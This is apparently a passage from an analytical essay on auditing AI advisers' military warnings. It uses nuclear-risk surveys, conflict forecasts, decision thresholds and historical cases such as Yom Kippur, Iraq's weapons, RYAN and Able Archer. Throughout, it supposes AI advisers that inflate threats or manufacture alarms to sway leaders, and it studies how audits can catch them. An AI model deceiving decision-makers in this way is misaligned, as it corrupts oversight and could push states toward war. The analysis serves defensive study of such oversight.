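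Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) describe their survey in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* as the largest systematic survey of experts on nuclear risk. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it with the Open Nuclear Network. The participants were 110 specialists, most with at least five years' experience relevant to nuclear policy, and 41 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. They answered one survey between March and May 2024 and another between June and August. The median participant spent nine hours on the two surveys and wrote about 4,200 words explaining their forecasts.

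The main question was how likely nuclear weapons are, by 2045, to kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period. The median estimate was 5% among experts, 1% among superforecasters and 10% in a sample of the US public. Spread evenly over the roughly 21 years to 2045, these are about 0.24%, 0.05% and 0.5% a year. The experts' figure is about one in 5,000 per month.

That is far too low to serve as a base rate for most alarms, because an AI is much more likely to warn of a mobilisation or a border clash than of 10 million deaths. The conditional answers are more useful to an auditor. The median participant thought violent conflict between Russia and NATO would triple the risk of catastrophe. The median expert gave a Chinese invasion of Taiwan a 25% chance by 2030, and thought it would roughly double the risk. So the same experts would use different base rates depending on what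 had already happened.

Older surveys asked about different events, which makes it hard to tell whether experts have changed their minds. In the Lugar Survey of 2005, 79 specialists gave a median 20% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years, or 2.2% a year. No attack came, but a 20% estimate implies an 80% chance of that outcome. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which 169 forecasters estimated a range of catastrophic risks. Williams and colleagues report that experts on catastrophic risks gave a median 1% chance that nuclear weapons would reduce the human population by at least 10% by 2030, while superforecasters gave a median of 0.5%.

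The Belfer Center's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war* contains the abstract of a later article that repeats the 5% and 1% figures from 2024. The article reports the same survey, so the matching figures do not give an official independent confirmation.

Medians also don't show how much experts disagree. Carnegie held three workshops in 2024, on North Korea, Russia and China, with 36 experts in total. Participants in each workshop considered four imaginary crises set in 2029, all beginning with 25 deaths. They estimated the chance of escalation from each stage to the next: 100 further deaths, a nuclear alert by the adversary, its use of a nuclear weapon in the region, US nuclear use, and a nuclear attack on a US state. Multiplying these estimates along the possible paths gave each participant's implied probability of all-out nuclear war.

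For one of the China crises, the answers differed by twenty orders of magnitude. If that crisis began again every second, one participant's estimate implied an all-out nuclear war after 11 seconds on average, and another's implied a wait of more than 2,000 times the age of the universe. Carnegie concedes that the smallest estimates probably all mean "practically impossible", but argues that one in 100,000 is meaningfully different from one in 10 billion. The answers varied so widely that it could not say whether crises with North Korea were more dangerous than crises with China or Russia. The participants' fields of expertise did not explain the differences.

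This is strong evidence that experts disagree, though the method may have exaggerated their disagreement. If someone's estimates are slightly too low at each of five steps, multiplying them gives a result that is far too low. More broadly, Scouras (2019) judges in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* that assessments of the likelihood of nuclear war rest largely on intuition and range from zero to certainty.

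### How accurate conflict forecasts have been

Researchers can score forecasts of ordinary fighting against thousands of months of data, but they have no such run of outcomes for nuclear war. The best-known public forecasting system is ViEWS, the Violence Early-Warning System, which began at Uppsala University. It combines many statistical models trained on data such as past violence, protests, elections and drought.

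In *ViEWS2020*, Hegre, Bell and colleagues (2020) tested an early version of the ViEWS conflict forecasting system, trained on data up to the end of 2015, by comparing its forecasts for African countries with what happened between 2016 and 2018. On average, its probabilities were close to the actual frequency of conflict, but few were above 75% or below 5%, so it did not separate dangerous cases from safe ones very well. It overestimated the risk that existing conflicts would continue, as in Sudan in 2017 and 2018, and underestimated the risk in countries that had been peaceful, such as Eritrea. The team then added models designed to predict new conflicts. They judged that the forecasts they had published from July 2018 to December 2019 did about as well as expected.

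An auditor who took base rates from a system with those faults would give too much credence to alarms about old trouble spots and too little to alarms about quiet borders. The second mistake is worse for early warning because officials are probably already watching the trouble spots.

More elaborate methods have not clearly solved this. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition to forecast deaths in armed conflict as a range of probabilities instead of a single number. Teams from 13 research institutions took part, and the organisers scored their forecasts against events from July 2024 onwards. According to the Peace Research Institute Oslo, the leader in February 2025 for both countries and smaller areas was Conflictology, a benchmark that the ViEWS team had supplied. It essentially assumes that the coming months will resemble the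 place's own recent record. This suggests that simple base rates work well over short periods, but such a method cannot foresee a war where there has been no fighting.

*The geometry of conflict* (2026) gives an example of the opposite error. On the border between Kenya and Somalia in the first half of 2023, ViEWS forecast more than seven deaths in each of 19 map squares, but only seven squares saw that many. The paper promotes a rival model, which forecast eight such squares, and this is a selected example, so it doesn't show how often ViEWS is wrong.

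*When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) tested how well several language models could assess a war while it was still going on. On questions about economic effects, the models' probabilities were on average 21 percentage points away from the outcome, compared with 50 points for always answering 50%. The models were less reliable on ambiguous strategic intentions. An auditor therefore has little reason to use one AI's estimate as the base rate when judging another AI's claim about a rival's intentions.

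Most of this record concerns civil wars, which are much more common than wars between states, so forecasts of a crisis between two nuclear powers would probably be less accurate.

### What a range of base rates does to an alarm

Suppose officials can agree only that the chance of serious deterioration in any month is between 1% and 20%. That range runs from about once every eight years to about once every five months. The higher rate would imply a very tense rivalry or a low bar for what counts as serious deterioration.

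In the earlier example, 10% of the advisers inflate threats. Across all advisers, an alarm sounds in 81% of dangerous periods and 13.5% of quiet ones, so an alarm multiplies the odds of danger by six. The probability of danger after an alarm therefore depends on the odds before it.

| Base rate | Danger after an alarm | If the adviser is honest | If the adviser inflates threats |
|---|---|---|---|
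| 1% | 6% | 14% | 1% |
| 5% | 24% | 46% | 5% |
| 20% | 60% | 80% | 20% |

Given the same alarm from the same AI, danger is unlikely in the top row and more likely than not in the bottom row. Examining the AI cannot remove this difference, because even if it were proven honest, the probability of danger could be anywhere from 14% to 80%.

Leaders may still be able to decide, because they need to know only whether the probability exceeds their response threshold. From that threshold they can calculate a *break-even base rate*, at which acting and not acting are equally good. With the earlier thresholds of 30% for putting forces on alert and 10% for another satellite pass, an unaudited alarm justifies the alert if the base rate is above 6.7%, and the satellite pass if it is above 1.8%. If the audit shows that the adviser is honest, these figures fall to 2.6% and 0.7%. Leaders who knew that the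 adviser was honest could then order the satellite pass without settling the base rate, because the range from 1% to 20% lies entirely above 0.7%. They would still have to argue about the alert, because 2.6% falls within that range.

### The break-even base rate for discrediting

The auditor can use the same method. Take the advisers above, let fact-checking remove the honest errors, and use an audit with d′ = 2 in which wrongful acceptance costs 10 and wrongful discrediting costs 5. If *b* is the base rate, the odds of a true warning against a manufactured alarm are

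(0.9 × 0.8 × *b*) / (0.1 × 0.9) = 8*b*.

Manufactured alarms therefore make up 93% of all alarms at a base rate of 1%, 71% at 5% and 38% at 20%. By the previous section's rule, the auditor should discredit an alarm when the likelihood ratio exceeds 8*b* × 5/10, which is 4*b*.

Suppose the audit's findings are half as likely if the alarm is manufactured as if it is true, a likelihood ratio of 0.5. The break-even base rate is then 0.5/4, or 12.5%. If the base rate is lower than that, the auditor should discredit the alarm even though the findings are evidence of a true warning, because so many alarms are manufactured. Officials who put the base rate at 3% can therefore agree with those who put it at 8% that the alarm should be discredited, since both figures are below 12.5%.

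As the base rate of genuine deterioration rises from 1% to 20%, the likelihood ratio required to discredit an alarm rises from 0.04 to 0.8. Whatever the true base rate within that range, the auditor should discredit any alarm with a ratio above 0.8 and accept any with a ratio below 0.04. The base rate affects the verdict only for alarms in between, which include 54% of the true warnings and 13% of the manufactured alarms. At a base rate of 5%, these make up about a quarter of all alarms.

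### Rules for the alarms in between

For the rest, the auditor needs a rule that does not depend on one agreed base rate. Statisticians have several.

The *minimax* rule selects the cutoff whose worst expected loss across all base rates is lowest. In this example, the audit at that cutoff discredits about 22% of true warnings, with a loss of 5 each, and passes about 11% of manufactured alarms, with a loss of 10 each. The expected loss is about 1.1 for a true warning and for a manufactured alarm, so it stays the same whatever the base rate.

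That protection has a drawback when the mix is favourable. In the previous section's first example, where 800 of 1,000 alarms were true, the best audit for these costs discredited 71 true warnings and caught 149 manufactured alarms. The minimax audit would discredit 176 true warnings and catch 178 manufactured alarms, so it would lose 105 more true warnings to catch 29 more manufactured alarms.

*Minimax regret* compares each rule with the best rule for the true base rate. The regret is the difference in loss between the two, and the auditor picks the cutoff that minimizes the largest possible regret. For base rates from 1% to 20%, that cutoff discredits 38% of true warnings and passes just under 5% of manufactured alarms. It is stricter than the minimax cutoff because manufactured alarms outnumber true warnings in most of that range.

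The previous section's rule, which discredits at most 5% of true warnings, is a *Neyman-Pearson* rule, named after the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson. Such a rule caps one error rate and makes the other as low as the evidence allows. Here, the lowest achievable rate of passing manufactured alarms is 36%. The table compares the expected loss per alarm under each of the three rules with the lowest that an auditor who knew the base rate could achieve.

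| Rule | Base rate 1% | Base rate 5% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best rule if the base rate is known | 0.31 | 0.86 | 1.09 |
| Minimax | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Minimax regret | 0.56 | 0.87 | 1.34 |
| Discredit at most 5% of true warnings | 3.36 | 2.65 | 1.54 |

Minimax is nearly ideal if the base rate is 20%, but if it is 1%, its loss is three and a half times the lowest possible. With minimax regret, the loss is never more than 0.25 above the lowest possible. The 5% cap does badly across the range of base rates because it protects true warnings when most alarms are manufactured and accepting a manufactured alarm is the worse error. An agency that instead capped the share of manufactured alarms it accepts at 5% would discredit 36% of true warnings, close to the minimax-regret result.

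The cap still has advantages that the table leaves out. It requires neither a base rate nor agreed costs, although, as the previous section showed, it implies a judgement about costs. Outsiders can also check whether the agency is keeping to it by submitting alarms of known origin to the audit. Checking a claim that the agency had minimised its regret would first require agreement on the range and the costs.

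### Whether worst-case rules waste information

Minimax regret depends on the ends of the range of base rates and ignores what officials know about which values inside it are more likely. In the example, it gives the same cutoff that an auditor would choose if sure that the base rate was 16%. That cutoff would stay the same even if new evidence convinced everyone that the rate was probably near 1%, as long as the evidence could not quite exclude 20%. People are also likely to argue about where the range should end, because raising the top from 20% to 50% would cut the share of true warnings discredited from 38% to 30%.

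Williams and colleagues make a good case for stating probabilities as numbers. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff thought the Bay of Pigs invasion had a 30% chance of success, but told President Kennedy it had "a fair chance", which he reportedly took to mean that the odds were favourable. They also cite work by Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues on a large geopolitical forecasting tournament, which found that forecasts became less accurate when precise numbers were replaced with broad ranges. Officials who give only a range may be discarding knowledge they have.

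A counterargument is that a precise number can be worse than none if nobody has grounds for it. Williams and colleagues accept that numbers can suggest more certainty than is warranted. Leaders do act on such estimates. Carnegie cites Bob Woodward's account that in autumn 2022 US intelligence put the chance of Vladimir Putin ordering the use of tactical nuclear weapons at 50% if Ukraine encircled Russian troops in Kherson. Joe Biden spoke of "Armageddon", and the fear apparently led to a diplomatic campaign to warn Moscow. The estimate may have been sound, but nobody could test it because Ukraine did not encircle the troops.

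Which side is right depends largely on whether anyone can learn from past forecasts of the same kind. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* contrasts "radical skeptics", who hold that small errors compound until long-range forecasting is hopeless, with "moderate meliorists", who think some skill is possible. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that most of the evidence for forecasting skill comes from questions about the next one to six months. An alarm about a border clash next month falls within that range, and such clashes are common enough for forecasters to check their accuracy, so discarding a decent forecast in favour of minimax would be wasteful. Estimates of the chance of nuclear use lack comparable evidence of forecasting skill.

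Officials can also average the values in the range, weighting each by how likely they think it is. If they give equal weight to 1%, 5% and 20%, they should use the mean, 8.7%, rather than the middle value, 5%. The best audit for 8.7% discredits 32% of true warnings and passes 6% of manufactured alarms, which is close to the result of the minimax-regret rule. The dispute between the two approaches has little practical effect for a range this narrow, but it has a large effect when estimates are as far apart as those in Carnegie's workshops, because the highest estimate then determines the average. If one expert says one in ten and another says one in a billion, the average is about one in 20, and it is still about one in 20 if the second expert says one in a trillion.

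## What each error costs

The formula for the discrediting threshold uses D, the harm of discrediting a true warning, and A, the harm of accepting a manufactured one. No published case shows how much harm either error does when the warning comes from an AI, but states have often ignored real warnings, and acted on false ones, from human sources and older machines. D and A include only the harm that the opposite verdict would have avoided, which after a missed attack may be far less than the losses of the whole war.

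### Israel's missed warning in 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on Yom Kippur, 6 October 1973. Reservists made up about 80% of the Israeli army's ground forces, and the army's plans relied on at least 48 hours' notice from Military Intelligence to call them up. *The 1973 Yom Kippur War* (Bar-Joseph, 2009) recounts that the army got ten hours' notice.

Israel had already had two alarms that came to nothing. In November 1972 sources of the Mossad, its foreign intelligence service, reported that Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, had ordered his army to open fire at the end of December. Israel State Archives' *December 1972* describes the meetings that followed. Eli Zeira, the head of Military Intelligence, put the chance that Egypt would try to cross the Suez Canal "close to zero". Prime Minister Golda Meir was less sure, and said of a war, "It isn't logical, it shouldn't happen, but it might".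 Sadat postponed the plan.

In the spring of 1973, new reports pointed to an attack in mid-May. In the usual account, the army prepared for war and called up some reservists, while Zeira again thought an attack unlikely. No attack came. Published figures for the cost of the alert range from about $10 million to several times that. But *The Collapse of the Israeli Intelligence's Conception* (2013) argues from minutes taken at the time that Israel's leaders did not think war was imminent, and that the army called up the reservists for an Independence Day parade. If so, the published figures overstate the cost of the false alarm.

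The alert may have had a larger hidden cost. According to the BESA Center (2020), an Israeli think tank, Zeira's success in the spring made his analysts more confident that Egypt and Syria were afraid to attack. Nobody in Israel knew, it adds, that Soviet pressure had held the two countries back. (*The Collapse of the Israeli Intelligence's Conception* rejects this too, and holds that no attack was due that spring.)

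The warnings in the autumn were stronger. According to Brookings, King Hussein of Jordan flew secretly to Israel on 25 September to meet its leaders, and Bar-Joseph reports that Hussein warned Meir of war. By the end of the month, almost the whole Syrian army was in position to attack. Egypt was massing troops at the canal for what it called an exercise. On 5 October, Zeira told his colleagues that the Soviet Union had sent 11 transport planes to Egypt and that most Soviet ships had left Alexandria, which he called very rare. He concluded, according to Ynetnews, that the likelihood of war was "still extremely low". By then, five of the six senior analysts who covered Egypt and Syria in his own research division thought war was certain or highly likely, but the leaders who read the division's reports did not know that.

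Zeira and his closest advisers believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft that could hit Israel's air bases and missiles that could deter Israel from striking deep inside Egypt. This theory became known as "the Concept". Egypt did not yet have these weapons, so each sign of war seemed to need another explanation, and Egypt's military exercises provided one. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (Copple, 2024) describes how Egypt had held an exercise by the canal every year since the late 1960s, until Israeli analysts expected an annual surge of troops. Two days before the attack, Egypt announced that it had sent 20,000 reservists home.

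Israel also had secret listening devices on the Egyptian side of the canal that might have settled the matter. According to Israel Hayom's *The 'ears of the country' weren't listening*, Zeira refused to switch them on and let his superiors believe the devices were working and had picked up nothing.

The analysts misjudged what the evidence meant, but they did not think their sources were trying to frighten them, so none of this was wrongful discrediting in the strict sense. The case still helps to estimate D, since a state that ignores a true warning is equally unprepared whatever its reason. The suspicion that warnings had been manufactured came years later, when Zeira claimed that Israel's best source in Egypt, Ashraf Marwan, had been a double agent. Zvi Zamir, who ran the Mossad in 1973, rejected the charge.

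Marwan's warning finally moved the government to act. He met Zamir in London late on 5 October and told him that the attack would come the next day. The message reached Israel at about four in the morning. Israel State Archives' *War with Egypt and Syria breaks out* describes Meir's 8:05 meeting. The chief of staff, David Elazar, wanted a large-scale call-up of the reserves, while the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, wanted a partial one. Meir sided with Elazar because she wanted Israel to be in the best possible position if war came. The call-up began at about nine. The first reservists were just reaching their bases when Egypt and Syria opened fire shortly before two.

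### What an earlier call-up could have saved

Bar-Joseph gives separate figures for the first 30 hours of fighting, before the reserves arrived in large numbers, and for the whole period up to May 1974, when Israel and Syria agreed to separate their forces.

| Israeli losses | First 30 hours | Whole period | Share in the first 30 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers killed | About 600 | 2,656 | 23% |
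| Tanks | About 300 | About 800 | 38% |
| Aircraft | 34 | 102 | 33% |

He blames the early losses mainly on the intelligence failure. An earlier call-up could not have saved all 600 men, because some would have died in any war that began with an attack on two fronts. Other mistakes added to the losses. Only three of the 300 tanks in Sinai were in position when the shooting started, although they belonged to the regular army and needed no call-up. *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War*, published by the Israeli security institute INSS, notes that Elazar had put the regular army on high alert the day before, despite Zeira's estimate. Elazar and Dayan wrongly assumed that it could hold until the reserves came.

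The surprise also contributed to some of the later losses. Israel lost almost 100 tanks on 8 and 9 October in failed attempts to push the Egyptians back to the canal. Bar-Joseph attributes the failure to poor command, but the army would have had less ground to win back if two reserve divisions had been in Sinai on the first day.

Avigdor Kahalani, who fought in the war, goes further, telling Al-Monitor (2023) that Israel could probably have avoided the war by mobilising two days earlier. D would then be the losses from the whole war. He may be right, since Egypt's plan depended on crossing the canal before Israel's reserves arrived, but the evidence is weak. The spring alert was once the best example of a call-up that deterred an attack, but historians now dispute whether it deterred anything. Sadat might also have waited for the reservists to go home and attacked a month later. The safest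 estimate is that an earlier call-up would have saved some hundreds of Israeli lives and a large share of the tanks and aircraft lost in the first two days, with a smaller chance that it would have prevented the war.

Missing the warning may also have brought nuclear weapons closer to use. According to the Hudson Institute, Dayan suggested on 7 October that Israel explode a nuclear weapon to deter its attackers, and Meir refused. Later that month, the United States raised its nuclear alert level when the Soviet Union threatened to intervene. Officials can start a war by mistake if they accept false alarms too readily, but rejecting true warnings can also leave a government desperate enough to consider nuclear weapons.

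Was Zeira's low estimate a good reason not to call up the reserves? The reasoning behind the discrediting threshold also yields a response threshold. Let F be the cost of taking an action when there is no danger, and M the cost of failing to take it when the danger is real. If *q* is the probability of genuine danger, acting is the cheaper choice when

**q > F / (F + M).**

If a needless call-up was one hundredth as bad as a missed one, Israel should have mobilised at any probability above about 1%. If it was one twentieth as bad, the threshold was about 5%. The Times of Israel reports that Zeira called the risk "lower than low" on 5 October. He gave no number, so his readers could not tell whether he meant a risk above or below 1%.

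### The 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons

The next cases are false alarms that people accepted or nearly accepted. Some were honest errors, but they still help to estimate A, because a state that invades a country over a false warning suffers the same losses whether its informant lied or its analysts misread a photograph.

In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies judged in a National Intelligence Estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. They wrote the estimate in about three weeks, at the request of senators who were about to vote on a war. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country, reported in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and had no active nuclear programme. In 2005 a presidential commission under Laurence Silberman and Charles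 Robb concluded that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about these weapons.

The claim about biological weapons rested heavily on an Iraqi engineer in Germany, code-named Curveball, who said he had worked on mobile laboratories for making them. American analysts relied mainly on reports of what he had told German intelligence. In 2011 he admitted to the *Guardian* that he had made the story up to help bring down Saddam Hussein. The nuclear claim relied on aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy. The CIA thought they were for centrifuges to enrich uranium, but specialists at the Department of Energy correctly thought they were for ordinary rockets.

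Curveball fabricated an alarm, and the agencies that believed him mostly made an honest error, as an AI would if it faithfully summarised forged documents. The Silberman–Robb commission found that analysts had not changed their judgements under political pressure, though it thought the climate had discouraged them from questioning the conventional view. But the unclassified version of the estimate left out many of the doubts and dissents in the secret one, and in 2008 a divided Senate committee found that some of the administration's public statements had gone beyond the intelligence. Readers of the unclassified version therefore got an exaggerated alarm, whether or not anyone meant to frighten them.

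The war killed about 4,500 American troops, and the Iraq Body Count project had recorded more than 100,000 violent civilian deaths by the end of 2011. As with Israel's losses, only some of these deaths can be attributed to the error. Paul Pillar, then the senior US intelligence officer for the region, later argued that the administration had decided on war for other reasons and used the intelligence to justify it. If he is right, a better estimate might have changed little. But the main public argument for the war was the threat of Iraqi weapons, and a sounder estimate would have made the vote in Congress harder to win. UN inspectors had returned to Iraq in November 2002 and visited hundreds of sites without finding any stockpiles, so the government could also have waited for more evidence without much harm.

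### RYAN and Able Archer

In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, told his officers that the United States was preparing for nuclear war. The KGB and Soviet military intelligence began a joint programme called RYAN, after the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack, to detect the preparations.

Most of what outsiders know about its rules comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for British intelligence. He and the historian Christopher Andrew later published Moscow's instructions. London officers had to count the lit windows and parked cars at government buildings, and watch for unusual activity outside working hours. They also had to look for blood donation drives and check whether the price paid to donors had gone up. Moscow did not realise that British blood donors are not paid. Other possible signs included a mass slaughter of cattle and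 approaches by the government to bankers and church leaders.

A list like this easily produces false alarms, because many of the signs are common in peacetime. Ministries work late on budgets, and hospitals run short of blood. No sign is much evidence of war planning unless an officer knows how often it appears when nobody is planning a war, and Moscow mainly asked officers to report the signs they saw.

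Gordievsky said that he and his colleagues in London did not believe an attack was coming. They reported alarming signs anyway, because Moscow had asked for them and an officer who sent none might look lazy. The reports made Moscow more worried, and it asked for more of them.

The programme also used a computer model. In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel that reviews US intelligence, completed a secret study of the Soviet war scare. The study, released in 2015, describes a KGB model with some 40,000 weighted pieces of military, economic and political data. The model set US power at 100 and scored the Soviet Union against it. Its operators thought the Soviet Union would be safe at about 60 to 70, but by 1984 its score had fallen to about 45.

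At most, the score measured how tempting an attack might look to an enemy. Even an accurate score could not have shown that an attack was coming, since many weak countries go decades without being attacked by stronger neighbors. But leaders who thought their country's score was 45 had reason to choose the most alarming explanation for the lit windows. The score also depended on thousands of weights that somebody at the KGB had chosen, and a minister who saw only the total could not tell which of them had lowered it.

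Of the cases here, RYAN comes closest to a manufactured alarm. The officers' instructions had inclined them to send alarming reports even when the evidence was poor, and an AI can "aim" to alarm in the same sense. The officers knew they were exaggerating the signs. Nobody has shown that their superiors also knowingly exaggerated, and the fear in Moscow seems to have been real.

Historians disagree about how much harm the reports did. In November 1983, NATO headquarters practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. The KGB sent its stations an urgent message reporting an alert at American bases, although there had been no alert, and the Soviet air force put some nuclear-armed aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher readiness. The 1990 study concluded that the United States might have unknowingly put its relations with the Soviet Union on a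 hair trigger.

In 1984, US intelligence had judged that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent war. The historian Simon Miles reached a similar conclusion in 2020, in *The War Scare That Wasn't*. Working from the archives of former Soviet allies, he found little sign that Moscow feared an attack during the exercise, and argued that RYAN was still far from fully working. The claim that Moscow did fear one relies a good deal on Gordievsky, who knew what London was sending but not what the Politburo believed. The aircraft did go on alert, but a cautious commander might have ordered that during any large NATO exercise. As far as anyone can show, accepting RYAN's reports led only to some wasted effort for the Soviet Union and a period of higher tension. If its leaders had acted on the reports with a first strike, the harm would have been far greater than any other in this section.

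### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, screens at the main US command centres showed a large Soviet missile attack. Fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command plane, though the president was not aboard. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles, and knew within minutes that the alarm was false. Data from a simulated attack had got into the live warning system.

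On 3 June 1980, displays at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, showed two missiles approaching, then many more, in numbers that kept changing. Bomber crews started their engines. The sensors had detected nothing. The false numbers appeared again three days later, and engineers traced them to a faulty 46-cent computer chip.

The Soviet system failed in a different way on 26 September 1983. Its satellites reported one missile launch from the United States and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later said that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles and that he did not trust the new system. Investigators concluded that sunlight reflected from high clouds had triggered the warnings.

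All three false alarms were honest errors. Someone had written the attack in the 1979 data as a test and did not mean the officers on duty to believe it. An audit that checked only for an intention to alarm would have passed all three. The officers caught the errors because they could compare each alarm with a second set of instruments or, in Petrov's case, with a sensible idea of what an attack would look like.

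These false alarms also did little harm. Crews lost sleep and aircraft burned fuel. It is hard to say how close they came to doing more. Petrov could not launch anything himself, and officers above him would have wanted confirmation from ground radar. In the American cases, no president had to make a decision. These episodes show that warning systems can produce convincing false alarms and that people caught three of them, but not how often people would catch future ones.

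### Why the response sets the cost ratio

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the state does about it. The Iraq estimate led to a war, while the 1979 false alarm led to a few flights, even though the Soviet missile attack it warned of would have been far worse than anything Iraq could have done. The harm from missing a real warning depends on what the state would have done if it had believed the warning.

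| Response | Cost of acting when there is no danger | Cost of failing to act when the danger is real |
|---|---|---|
| More intelligence collection | Money, time taken from other targets, and perhaps the exposure of a source | Leaders go on deciding with poor evidence and may lose the time for better options |
| Dispersing aircraft, ships or missiles | Wear, accidents, and an adversary who may notice and do the same | The first blow may destroy forces at their bases |
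| Public mobilisation | Lost work and wages, and a risk that the adversary mobilises in reply | Too few troops meet the attack |
| Pre-emptive strike | The state starts a war without cause and may lose its allies | The enemy strikes first, with its forces intact |
| Launch on warning | The state starts a nuclear war | The state loses the weapons that the attack can reach |

Collecting more intelligence usually has so little downside that even a small probability of danger justifies it. The Israeli listening devices were a partial exception, because Egypt might have discovered them if Israel had switched them on. But by 5 October, the possible loss of a few devices was trivial compared with the chance of a war the next day.

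Dispersal can matter as much as mobilisation and is easier to reverse. In June 1967 Israel destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground in a few hours. Aircraft scattered over many airfields would have been harder to hit. But an adversary may not be able to tell protective dispersal from preparation for an attack, particularly when submarines leave port or mobile missiles leave their garrisons.

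A needless mobilisation can do far more harm than the loss of wages. In 1914 Russia's general mobilisation led Germany to mobilise and declare war. Suppose a needless call-up does 1 unit of harm and a missed one does 100, which gives the earlier response threshold of about 1%. If the needless call-up also has a 1% chance of setting off a war that does 1,000 units of harm, its expected harm rises from 1 to 11, and the threshold rises to about 10%. In 1973 some Israeli officials feared that a full call-up would lead to escalation. It might equally have deterred Egypt, and nobody could have reliably estimated either effect.

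The same morning, Elazar proposed a pre-emptive strike, telling the meeting it would give Israel a "huge advantage and save many lives", as Ynetnews' *Morning of Yom Kippur War* reports. Meir and Dayan refused, although the evidence had just persuaded Meir to call up the reserves. She expected to need American arms and diplomatic support, and feared losing both if Israel fired first. Tsoref's *Golda Meir’s Leadership in the Yom Kippur War* records that she regretted the decision the next day, when the fronts were giving way. By November she was defending it again, with some reason, since the Americans had by then airlifted weapons to Israel.

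Marwan's warning was as likely to be true when Meir considered the strike as when she considered the call-up. She could accept it as grounds for the call-up but not for the strike because the consequences of being wrong were different. They would have been different for an auditor too. Suppose fact-checking has removed the honest errors and the auditor puts the probability of manufacture at 40%.

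| If acceptance would lead to | Cost ratio D/A | Discrediting threshold | Verdict at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A call-up | 100 | 99% | Accept |
| A pre-emptive strike | 1/3 | 25% | Discredit |
| A nuclear launch | 1/1,000 | 0.1% | Discredit |

The ratios are invented, but the auditor knows exactly as much about the AI in the first row as in the last.

An audit normally gives one verdict on an alarm, and officials choose their response afterwards. The costs in the formula therefore have to include every response they might choose after accepting the alarm, weighted by its probability. Even a 1% chance that acceptance leads to a nuclear launch can outweigh all the other costs and push the threshold so low that the audit discredits nearly every alarm. Officials can avoid this by ruling out irreversible action based on the AI's alarm alone. The largest costs then drop out of A, and the auditor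 can set a high threshold that protects true warnings from being discredited.

That works only if leaders follow the rule. Accepting an alarm may change how they interpret everything else, and a reversible step can lead to an irreversible one, as nearly happened when a chatbot's error about a Chinese ship led to the dispatch of an armed boarding party. An agency that doubts its leaders' restraint should include some of the harm from a needless strike in A, even if the written rules forbid such a strike.

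The range of responses also shrinks as time passes. In *Warning Intelligence*, Cynthia Grabo, a US warning analyst for 30 years, distinguishes strategic warning, which comes early enough for leaders to take countermeasures, from tactical warning, which comes when the attack has begun or is about to. On 4 October Israel could have called up its reserves in time. Two days later it could make up for the delay only by striking first. Discrediting an early warning can therefore do serious harm even when another one follows, because by then the only responses left may be those that do the most harm if the warning is wrong.

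### Forces that can survive a first strike

Launch on warning means firing nuclear missiles after sensors report an attack but before the enemy's warheads land. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, so a president might have only a few minutes to decide. Nobody can recall a missile after launch.

A state would launch early mainly to use missiles that the attack would otherwise destroy in their silos. Launching early does not stop the incoming warheads. How much the state loses by waiting therefore depends on which of its weapons would survive the attack. The United States has 400 missiles in silos, but it also keeps missile submarines at sea, where an enemy would struggle to find them. If it waited and the attack was real, it could still retaliate.

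Suppose that launching in error does 1,000 units of harm. For a state whose only missiles stand in known silos, losing them might do 100 units, so its response threshold for launching is 1,000/1,100, or 91%. It would accept up to a 9% chance of starting a nuclear war by mistake. If submarines would preserve its ability to retaliate, waiting might do only 1 unit of harm, and the threshold rises to 99.9%. Submarines give the state time to find out whether the alarm is true, though they provide no evidence about it themselves.

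Survivable forces may also make an attack less likely. Albert Wohlstetter, an American strategist, argued in 1959 that deterrence depends on the weapons that would survive a first strike, because an enemy gains little by attacking forces that can still hit back. If he was right, survivable forces lower both the base rate of genuine attacks and the harm that could come from waiting for proof.

Supporters of launch on warning have two reasonable replies. An attack might kill the leaders or cut their communications with the submarines, so the country may be unable to retaliate even if some of its missiles survive. And an enemy that knows the silos will be empty when its warheads arrive has less reason to attack them. Both replies support keeping the option and protecting command posts and communications, but they give much less support to launching on a doubtful alarm.

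The same reasoning applies to ordinary armies. Elazar and Dayan thought that Israel's regular forces could hold both fronts until the reserves arrived. If they had been right, waiting for firmer evidence would have done little harm. They were wrong, so they underestimated D. An agency that lowers its estimate of the harm from waiting because it has submarines, bunkers or a strong front line ought to test whether those would hold.

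### Which error is worse

People who study surprise attacks tend to consider missing a warning the more serious error. In *Anticipating Surprise*, Grabo (2002) says the lasting faults of warning include failing to perceive threats that are unlikely but very dangerous and failing to listen to minority views. Copple, writing about Yom Kippur and Pearl Harbor, argues that leaders who wait for an unambiguous warning will rarely get one, and should base their plans on ambiguous ones. She sees the same fault in October 2023, when Hamas surprised Israel after officials had dismissed a captured Hamas plan as "aspirational". Her example of success is the warning the US and Britain gave about three months before Russia invaded Ukraine, when France and Germany did not believe that Vladimir Putin was serious.

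These cases strongly support acting early on weak evidence when the action is a call-up, a reconnaissance flight or a shipment of defensive weapons. They are a weaker guide to how often warnings are right, because historians write books about the attacks that happened, but few about the minority analysts who predicted attacks that didn't. Grabo points out that there is also a distortion in the other direction, since successful warnings get little credit. When an attack doesn't happen, nobody can prove that the warning prevented it.

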